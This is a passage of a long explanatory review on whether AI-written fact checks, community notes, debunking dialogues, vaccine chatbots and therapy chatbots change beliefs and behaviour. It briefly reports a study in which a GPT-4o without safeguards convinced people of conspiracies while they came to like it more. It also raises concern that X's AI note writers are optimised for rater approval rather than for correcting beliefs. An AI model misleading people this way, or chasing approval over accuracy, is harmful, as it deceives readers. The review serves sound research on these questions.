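| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Here the output rating agreed with the outcome, since the chatbot was usually right and trust usually moved in the right direction. In the table, a wrong verdict on a true headline moved trust about as far as a right one did, which may be why accuracy was a good guide in this case. The average effect on trust in true headlines therefore depends mostly on how often the chatbot is right. Based on the figures from study 1, a chatbot that always gave a clear verdict and was right about 90% of true headlines would raise trust in them by 0.74 points on average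 (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96). At 60% accuracy the gain would be 0.17 points, and at 50% it would be about zero.

The effect of uncertainty is much harder to predict. An "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, whereas an unsure answer in the 2023 trial raised belief in them. The effect on true headlines also reversed between the two studies. A rating scheme that rewards a system for admitting uncertainty may be sensible, but its designers can't assume that readers will interpret the admission as intended.

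He and colleagues also gave the chatbots a political slant. One searched left-leaning outlets and spoke from a left-leaning perspective, while the other used right-leaning outlets and a right-leaning perspective. Correct verdicts shifted readers' trust in headlines even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to their own. The exception was modest and came from the first study, where trust in true headlines that were politically uncomfortable for a reader rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

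The main weakness of the GPT-5.1 studies is that no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some people might have changed their ratings anyway, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from an LLM moved 0.35 points closer to the truth, but a control group also moved 0.10 points closer, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the LLM's effect by 40%. The false headlines in the GPT-5.1 studies also came from fact-checking websites, and the chatbot had instructions to consult such sites, so a new rumour would be a harder test.

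### Asking Grok

People already ask chatbots for fact checks in public. Users of X can tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, under a post. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

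The researchers compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's verdicts agreed with the professionals' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did so 57.7% of the time. The professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, outside X, came close enough to 64.0% that the difference could be due to chance. An accuracy score therefore needs a human benchmark, since 100% may not be attainable on posts that experts dispute.

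Renault and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the chatbots' fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. So fact checks that agreed moderately with experts still had a worthwhile effect. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which did not happen with Perplexity. Rating only the text would miss this, because the text is the same whether or not readers see the chatbot's name.

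Participants in a survey experiment have to look at the fact check, whereas most readers on a real platform see a short reply while scrolling. The closest evidence on such replies predates AI fact checks. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people real Facebook posts about COVID-19 in March 2021. Some saw false posts with a brief corrective comment, some saw the comment with a link to a news organisation's fact check, and a control group saw no comments.

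The corrections reduced belief in the false posts, and willingness to share them, by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Most of these effects were not statistically significant. The largest effect on belief was a drop of 0.16 points, or 11%, in India when the comment included a link. Across all three countries, links made no significant difference. Belief in true posts hardly changed, so discernment improved only slightly. In the UK, so few people believed the false posts before seeing a correction that there was little room to reduce belief further.

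Nobody rated the quality of these comments, so we can't tell from this study whether better ones would have worked better. The results do suggest that a change of about a tenth of a point is a sensible starting expectation for an AI reply under a post. Even a reply twice as effective as the best of these would move the average by only about a third of a point. The larger changes with GPT-5.1 occurred among people who had to discuss every headline with it. Longer conversations designed to change someone's mind about a conspiracy theory or a vaccine demand even more of the reader's attention.

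### AI-written Community Notes

X also attaches corrections to posts more prominently, through Community Notes. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm gives higher scores to notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them.

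In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on the platform from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that enough users had flagged, Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was necessary and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 notes the system published with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

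Raters liked the AI notes more, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among politically central raters. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and shrank towards both political extremes. Raters more often praised the AI notes' sources and less often called them argumentative. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. But raters were also more likely to say that an AI note was not needed, often because the system had corrected a joke.

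Even so, X showed only 13% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. As a result, the better notes reached fewer readers, as in the earlier invented example, where longer replies scored higher but lost part of their audience.

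*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with notes that Grok drafts and then revises after volunteers suggest changes. Raters generally found the notes more helpful after revision. But X showed these collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had no other notes, so they may still have been worth writing.

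A "helpful" vote is an output rating. It records what a volunteer thinks of the note, and nobody checks whether later readers stop believing the post. It is better than most such ratings because the voters use a live platform and have varied politics. The vote also directly affects what the public sees, since a note that too few people find helpful is never shown.

X now rewards AI writers for these votes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that an AI writer's daily quota depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. X's own AI writer drafts up to three notes with each of two models and keeps the draft from each model that a classifier scores highest. It then discards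 any that are unlikely to succeed, and it deletes published notes that are doing badly. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed to the public.

The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined, which is a clear benefit. The risk is that the system selects notes that please raters, whether or not they correct anyone's beliefs. The company's writer also prioritises posts where a note is likely to be approved. This saves volunteers' time, but it may steer the system away from divisive falsehoods, where agreement is rare and a correction might be especially valuable.

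### What notes do to reposting

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. They could not assign notes at random, so they compared each post that received one with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of posts without public notes. They chose this average so that its reposts, likes, replies and views followed the same path as the original post's until the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the two afterwards.

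After they appeared, notes cut reposts by 46%, likes by 44% and views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only 11.6%, because most of them, about three-quarters by these figures, came before the note. If notes had appeared after only half of the reposts and had been just as effective from then on, the total reduction would have been about 23%.

X reported from its own randomised test that notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a much larger set of posts and estimated a 62% reduction in spread, but warned that notes may arrive too late for the most viral stage. Another analysis by the same group found no effect on engagement, as *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points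 out. On balance, notes probably reduce reposting, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Fewer reposts don't prove that beliefs changed, since someone may still believe a post but be embarrassed to share it.

Slaughter and colleagues studied posts from before X allowed AI note writers, so it is unclear whether AI notes reduce reposting as much as human notes do. AI notes might be less effective because of their style. Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions in engagement when notes used simpler language, although they did not vary the wording experimentally. Li and Bakker's AI notes were a third longer than the human ones and about two and a half school grades harder to read, yet raters preferred them.

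Speed could easily outweigh this. The company's AI writer was first on 60% of the posts that other writers also wrote notes for, and an earlier note can prevent more reposts. A plain note that appears within the hour may do more good than an excellent one that appears the next day, even if raters score the later one higher.

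## AI conversations about conspiracy theories and vaccines

In a conversation, an AI system can ask why a person holds a belief and respond to those reasons, whereas someone writing a fact check for a headline or a single reply to a hateful post has to guess them. Researchers have tested such conversations on three increasingly demanding outcomes: whether people lose confidence in a conspiracy theory, whether parents intend to vaccinate their children, and whether they then do so.

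### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now well out of date, condensed each description into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who gave at least 50.

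The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two conversations with the model, each three rounds long. In the treatment group, the model received everything the participant had written and argued against the theory. In the control group, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Both groups talked to an AI and rated the same sentence twice, so neither activity can explain a difference between the groups.

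In the first study, which had 774 participants, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In a larger second study, the difference was 12.3 points. In both studies, people who discussed their theory ended up about 20% less confident in it. That figure is the average drop in confidence, not the share of people who gave up their theory. In the first study, 27.4% of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

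The effect also lasted, and the first group's belief had not measurably risen again when the researchers contacted them after 10 days and after two months. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

This system's output rating agreed with the outcome. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the conversations did not significantly change their belief in it.

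In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the published analysis did not screen participants exactly as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers released corrected data in September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and the reduction in conspiracy beliefs is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The errors are embarrassing for a prize-winning paper, but they don't seem to affect its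 conclusion.

### Which parts of the conversation matter

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which were necessary. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
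| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly worse than the standard one. In that version, the model still told participants that their theory was false, so politeness towards the AI or a wish to please the researchers probably can't explain most of the effect in the other versions. The remaining differences could be due to chance. Each altered version had only about 130 to 140 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect a change only if it removed more than half of the effect.

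In a second experiment, GPT-5.2 either held a full conversation with the participant or wrote a single message answering the participant's reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after an unrelated conversation. Measured against the unrelated conversation, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Most of the benefit seems to come from answering the person's own reasons with evidence, and much less from the back-and-forth.

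These experiments can help in designing output ratings because they show which features of a text change its readers. A rater who looked for factual argument would correctly rank the version without facts last. One who preferred thorough replies would probably mark down the short version, even though it showed no sign of working less well. Costello and colleagues also used language models to label the content of the conversations. Larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy, though this evidence is only correlational.

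*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so deference to a machine does not seem to explain the effect. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. Perceived political bias is more of an obstacle. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when people perceived it as biased.

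If facts are so important, the method should do worse when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, roughly half the effect in the 2024 experiments. They also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk. The list is a harder comparison than an unrelated chat, but it was not tailored to the participant's reasons.

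The conversations had weaker effects on anything beyond those beliefs. The Kirk conversations did not reduce support for political violence, which was already low. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed it with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But a preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church.

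How these studies measure belief also helps explain their large effects, because participants rate the exact claim the model has just argued against. A meta-analysis covered in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* found larger effects when the arguments directly addressed the belief being measured. In the first of the 2024 studies, average belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by only 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group.

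An AI system can also be persuasive when it is wrong. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes conversations in which a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants' beliefs moved in whichever direction the model argued, and they thought better of the AI afterward. User ratings would therefore probably not protect well against a persuasive system that is wrong. The damage was reversible. After the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and showed them a rebuttal, belief was 5.8 points lower than before the conversation.

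### Parents' intentions to vaccinate

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical cancer and several other cancers, and vaccination prevents about 90% of them. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not received it. On average, parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

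The trial had four groups of parents. One received no message. Another read about 600 words of information from health authorities in their own country. The other two talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and told each parent's main reason for hesitating. The chatbot wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and kept each message to three sentences for the other.

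| Increase in intention compared with no message (points) | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaflet | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Standard chatbot | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Short-reply chatbot | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

Both chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate compared with no message, but the existing leaflet also raised it, by 13.5 points. The standard chatbot was statistically indistinguishable from the leaflet, and the short-reply chatbot was 5 points worse (p = 0.023). A health department that had compared the chatbots only with no message could truthfully have announced that a three-minute chat raises intention by 12 points, and might well have bought the chatbot.

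Sehgal and colleagues conclude that only the leaflet had a lasting effect, because only its advantage over no message was still significant after 45 days. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the standard chatbot's advantage over no message was nearly significant (p = 0.053) and neither chatbot differed significantly from the leaflet at that point. It is safer to conclude that the chatbots were never clearly better than the leaflet.

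The trial may have overstated the effects of both the chatbots and the leaflet. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups gave no answer immediately afterwards, compared with 13% in the leaflet group and 10% in the group without a message. Many of them had started the session and then left. The researchers also kept the leaflet on screen for at least three minutes, and few parents would read one for that long at home.

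A clinician read 50 of the chatbots' more factual replies and found them all accurate and appropriate. Parents rated the standard chatbot as more empathetic than the leaflet and spent 69 seconds longer with it, but it was no more persuasive. Their ratings of how effective the message was matched the persuasion results more closely, since they rated the short-reply chatbot below the leaflet.

A conversation beat a list of facts about an assassination but not a leaflet about a vaccine, which is a little surprising. Perhaps parents' worries, such as side effects, are common enough that a good leaflet can answer most of them, while people's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory vary much more. The leaflet also came from public health agencies with years of practice, whereas the researchers compiled the list of facts within days.

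### From intention to behaviour

Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots significantly increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they do the *intention–behaviour gap*. As *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out, correlations from surveys can't measure this gap. For the same reason, they can't show which anti-smoking message works best.

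Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experimental tests in which a treatment had raised people's intentions. According to McDermott (2016), intention rose by an average of 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, so behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention. This ratio is only a rough guide, because McDermott adds that a later meta-analysis reached a contrasting result, and some treatments may change behaviour by routes other than intention.

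Applying it to the HPV trial shows how small an effect on vaccination to expect. After 45 days, the standard chatbot's advantage over no message was 0.11 SD of intention. If 55% of that carries over, behaviour should rise by about 0.06 SD. About 9% of the parents who were still answering said their child had been vaccinated, and the SD of a yes-or-no outcome with that frequency is √(0.09 × 0.91), or about 0.29. The expected increase is therefore:

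0.06 × 0.29 ≈ 0.017

That is 1.7 percentage points. With about 220 parents left in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 8 points or more. The estimated odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the standard chatbot, but the plausible range ran from slightly lower odds to more than triple. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot increased vaccination.

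### Appointments and vaccinations in China

A larger trial did find a change in behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, worked with 10 middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province, in areas where families had to pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. They randomly assigned 180 school classes, and the analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls who had neither had the vaccine nor booked it. (Parents in the same class tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of parents assigned individually.)

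For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4-based chatbot that drew on a database public health experts had checked. Parents in the other classes had only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

| After two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2 points |
| Appointment booked | 5.8% | 1.7% | 4.1 points |
| Either of these | 7.1% | 1.8% | 5.3 points |
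| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% | 31.5 points |

After adjustment for differences between families, parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to have booked or obtained a vaccination. Offering the chatbot to 1,000 parents led about 53 more of them to do so, with about 12 obtaining a vaccination and the rest booking an appointment. The trial ended too soon to show how many appointments families kept, and the vaccine that most parents preferred was expensive and in short supply.

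Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. A developer who used willingness as a proxy for vaccination would have concluded that the chatbot had failed. The likely explanation is that most parents were already willing and needed practical help. They often asked the chatbot about prices, scheduling and availability, and its database covered where to go and how to book. A system can therefore help when people intend to do something but have not yet done it.

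The main weakness of the trial is its comparison group. Coordinators sent parents a link to the chatbot every four days, and these reminders alone may have prompted some of them to act. No group received the same reminders with a leaflet, which would have been a much harder test, given how well the leaflet did in Sehgal and colleagues' trial. Parents also reported their own behaviour and knew whether they had the chatbot. About 19% of parents in each group did not answer the final survey, and the analysis excluded them. If they are all counted as having done nothing, 5.7% of parents with the chatbot acted, compared with 1.5% of those without it, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the result.

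Hou and colleagues had six public health professionals and 20 parents try the chatbot before the trial and improved it in response, but they report no scores for its replies. Parents could choose between an "expert" that gave detailed answers with references and a "nurse" that gave warmer ones. Many raters would probably have preferred the expert's references. Among parents who used the nurse, 9.6% booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. This difference may not be due to the nurse, because parents chose which to use and those who tried the nurse may already have been keener on vaccination.

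In the conspiracy experiments, conversations that passed a fact check almost perfectly also changed beliefs for at least two months. This is strong evidence against the idea that good AI text generally fails once it reaches real people, which the trials of counterspeech and early ChatGPT fact checks might suggest on their own. The Chinese trial suggests that a chatbot can change behaviour too. Accuracy was not enough to predict success, though, since the clinician also found no errors in the vaccine chatbots that did no better than a leaflet.

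Attention may explain much of the difference, since people in the conspiracy experiments had agreed to spend several minutes on the conversation. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. In China, at least 81% of the parents who were offered the chatbot opened it, but class teachers had recruited them and coordinators kept reminding them. Use was far lower at the Sichuan hospital.

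## Therapy chatbots and the choice of comparison group

Therapy chatbots talk with the same person over weeks, usually to relieve depression or anxiety. Many draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep them low or anxious. The chatbots' replies often get good ratings, and in most trials users feel better afterwards. It's much harder to tell how much of this improvement the chatbot caused, and the answer depends largely on what the comparison group received.

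### Ratings of the therapy

Therapists can struggle to tell a chatbot's therapy from a person's. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak et al., 2026) cites a study in which therapists read transcripts and tried to identify which involved a chatbot. They were right 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Some ratings favour the AI. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a study by the British company Limbic, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text-based CBT session. Limbic's system scored higher at delivering CBT than both licensed therapists and language models without Limbic's additions. The study was randomised and double-blind, but its headline result is still an output rating, a score for the session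 itself. One session is also too short to show whether someone recovers from depression.

Other ratings are more mixed. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers scored a chatbot on the scale used for human therapists. They found that it showed remarkable empathy but didn't consistently adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

Safety tests give more reason for concern. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI trained on mental health conversations. Some of the researchers work for the company. They gave Ash ten clinical test prompts 100 times each, without the safety filters of the public version, and 87.7% of the replies passed. The researchers describe this rate as within the range for human therapists, but about one reply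 in eight failed. On other benchmarks, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18–52% for general-purpose frontier models.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built from a language model and dialogues written by experts. Michael Heinz and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

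Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions of the system were rated consistent with best practice in therapy, and that this gave the team the confidence to run the trial.

The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average changes in both groups.

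| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth publicised a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression who used the Therabot chatbot. That figure only compares their scores at the end with their own scores at the start. Their scores fell by 7.93 points, so if that is the 51% reduction, they started at about 15.5. People on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points without the chatbot, or about 27% if they started at the same level, so more than half of the publicised improvement would probably have happened anyway. The effect of being offered Therabot is the difference of 3.71 points, about 24% of the starting score.

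The 3.7-point difference between the groups is still a worthwhile benefit, since it exceeds the smallest difference that matters to patients, which Kuta and colleagues put at about 3.3 points. It falls short of the 5-point threshold that Heinz and colleagues used, although Therabot users' own improvement exceeds that threshold.

The other results also favoured Therabot. Its advantage over the waiting list for anxiety was 0.84 SD after four weeks and 0.79 SD after eight. For concerns about weight, it was 0.82 SD after four weeks and 0.63 SD after eight. These are large effects by the usual conventions, although the plausible range for weight concerns at eight weeks ran from 0.07 to 1.18. Only seven people dropped out, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the results.

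Therabot was rated well and also improved symptoms, which counts in favour of output ratings. But the trial compared Therabot with no treatment and assigned no one to a therapist. It therefore doesn't support the statement its senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, made to Dartmouth that the results were comparable to gold-standard cognitive therapy. C4TBH, a research centre at Dartmouth, says in its summary that future studies should include an active control and a comparison with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

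### Why people improve without treatment

People on a waiting list often get better, partly because of *regression to the mean*. Depression scores go up and down, and trials enrol people whose scores are high on the day they sign up. Some of those people are having an unusually bad week, and their next score is likely to be lower whatever they do.

Some invented numbers show how large this can be. Suppose that the people who see an advertisement for a trial have an average PHQ-9 score of 9, and that the correlation between a person's scores two months apart is 0.6. The trial accepts only those with high scores, who average 15. If nobody receives treatment, their expected average two months later is:

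9 + 0.6 × (15 − 9) = 12.6

The average has fallen by 2.4 points, or 16%, though only time has passed. The fall is larger still because people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many episodes of depression ease on their own.

A waiting list solves this problem because both groups have the same tendency to improve, but it doesn't control for expectation effects. Participants know whether they have the chatbot, and they report their own symptoms. Those who have it may feel more hopeful or want to give the researchers good news, while those waiting may feel disappointed or put off doing anything else about their problem. Hull and colleagues cite an average placebo effect of 0.28 SD for digital interventions, which is about 1.6 points on the PHQ-9. If Therabot users had a placebo response of that size and people on the waiting list had none, it would account for a little over 40%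 of the 3.7-point difference.

Participants in the Therabot trial selected themselves by answering an advertisement, so they were probably more open to AI than most patients. They were also well educated, with about 60% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Randomisation doesn't correct for such differences between the participants and the people on a hospital's waiting list.

The pilot study of Ash had no control group. It followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, and after 10 weeks their depression had fallen by 0.93 SD and their anxiety by 0.79 SD. These large improvements held up after a year. The fall in depression is roughly 4.6 points on the PHQ-9 (0.93 times the SD of the starting scores), from a starting average of 15.5. People on Therabot's waiting list started at about the same level and improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks. A fall of this size is therefore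 weak evidence that Ash has an effect, though the comparison doesn't show that it has none, because the two samples may differ in other ways.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could reflect spontaneous recovery or placebo effects. They argue that it is larger than would be expected from earlier therapy trials, in which control groups improved by 16% on average. Therabot's waiting-list group improved by 27%, which shows how far a particular group can be from that average.

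The Ash figures also depend on who stayed. The analysis included only people who completed at least one later questionnaire, and just 54% of participants were still using the app in weeks 7 to 10. When the researchers grouped people by how their symptoms and social lives changed, 57.2% were "non-responding", 37.1% were improving and 5.7% were improving rapidly. The average improvement can therefore be large even if most users get little out of the app.

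Before-and-after comparisons can also hide a benefit. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to a well-being app called Flourish or a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024. Students on the waiting list became less mindful as the term went on, and their scores for flourishing, a broad measure of well-being, fell slightly. Students with the app stayed about the same on both. Without a control group, the app would have seemed to have no effect on either measure.

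The app's users also reported more positive emotion than the control group, by 0.33 SD in the last week, and a little more resilience and belonging. The app had no significant effects on depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers point out that the students weren't a clinical sample and used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes. Six improved significantly, but their p-values range from 0.020 to 0.047, so none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

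Nobody rated Flourish's replies in the trial. As further evidence of benefit, Cachia and colleagues report that 58% of users spontaneously described improvements in their well-being. But users can't know how they would have felt without the app, so these comments have the same weakness as a before-and-after comparison. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another owns shares in it. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, without an active control, they can't rule out that the benefit came from feeling supported in general.

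### Trials against an alternative

A trial of an older kind of chatbot shows how much an active control can change the conclusion. Foran, Kubb and colleagues, in *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (2024), randomised 1,345 American adults to either Zenny, a WhatsApp chatbot, or links to three free wellness websites. Zenny messaged users every day for a month. It led them through a decision tree with 40 modules on topics such as relaxation and problem-solving, and didn't generate its own text.

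Well-being rose by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale with Zenny and by 5.6 points with the websites. No main outcome, including well-being, differed significantly between the groups. Judging by the reported standard error, Zenny's advantage in well-being is unlikely to have been more than about 0.15 SD. Without the control group, the researchers could have reported a highly significant improvement (p < 0.001) and credited it to the chatbot.

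This result is also limited because only 42% of participants completed the final survey, and many people assigned to Zenny never opened it. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the chatbot and the websites helped equally or not at all.

A trial with three groups can separate these possibilities. Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults, none of whom were receiving psychiatric treatment, to ChatMind, a generative chatbot designed for a structured form of brief therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to no chatbot. They asked the ChatMind group to complete nine sessions over three weeks, and the ChatGPT group to have nine conversations about whatever was bothering them.

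Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. These similar results suggest that nearly all of ChatMind's benefit came from something the two chatbots share, perhaps a sympathetic conversation, time set aside to think about a problem, or the expectation of feeling better.

The evidence for even this benefit is modest. Both effects are below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest worthwhile difference, and neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind's effect was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046), but the researchers had used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test with the same correction would give about 0.09. The comparison between the chatbots is also imprecise,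 since the true difference could be nearly half an SD in favor of either one. More than a third of participants didn't complete the final survey, and nobody rated either chatbot's replies.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, assigned 45 students to a chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions, or to one of two active controls, a general-purpose chatbot or a static website. The specialised chatbot's users showed a larger positive shift in the sentiment of their text than the general chatbot's users (p = 0.02). Sentiment in a conversation is an even more distant proxy for health than a symptom questionnaire, and the researchers don't claim the chatbot works as a treatment.

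The most encouraging result comes from a trial in *JAMA Network Open* with university students in psychological distress. It compared a conversational AI platform with a waiting list and with face-to-face group therapy, which is a much harder test. After 12 weeks, anxiety was lower with the AI than with group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

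Results outside universities can be less favourable. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year.

### What happens when reviewers combine the trials

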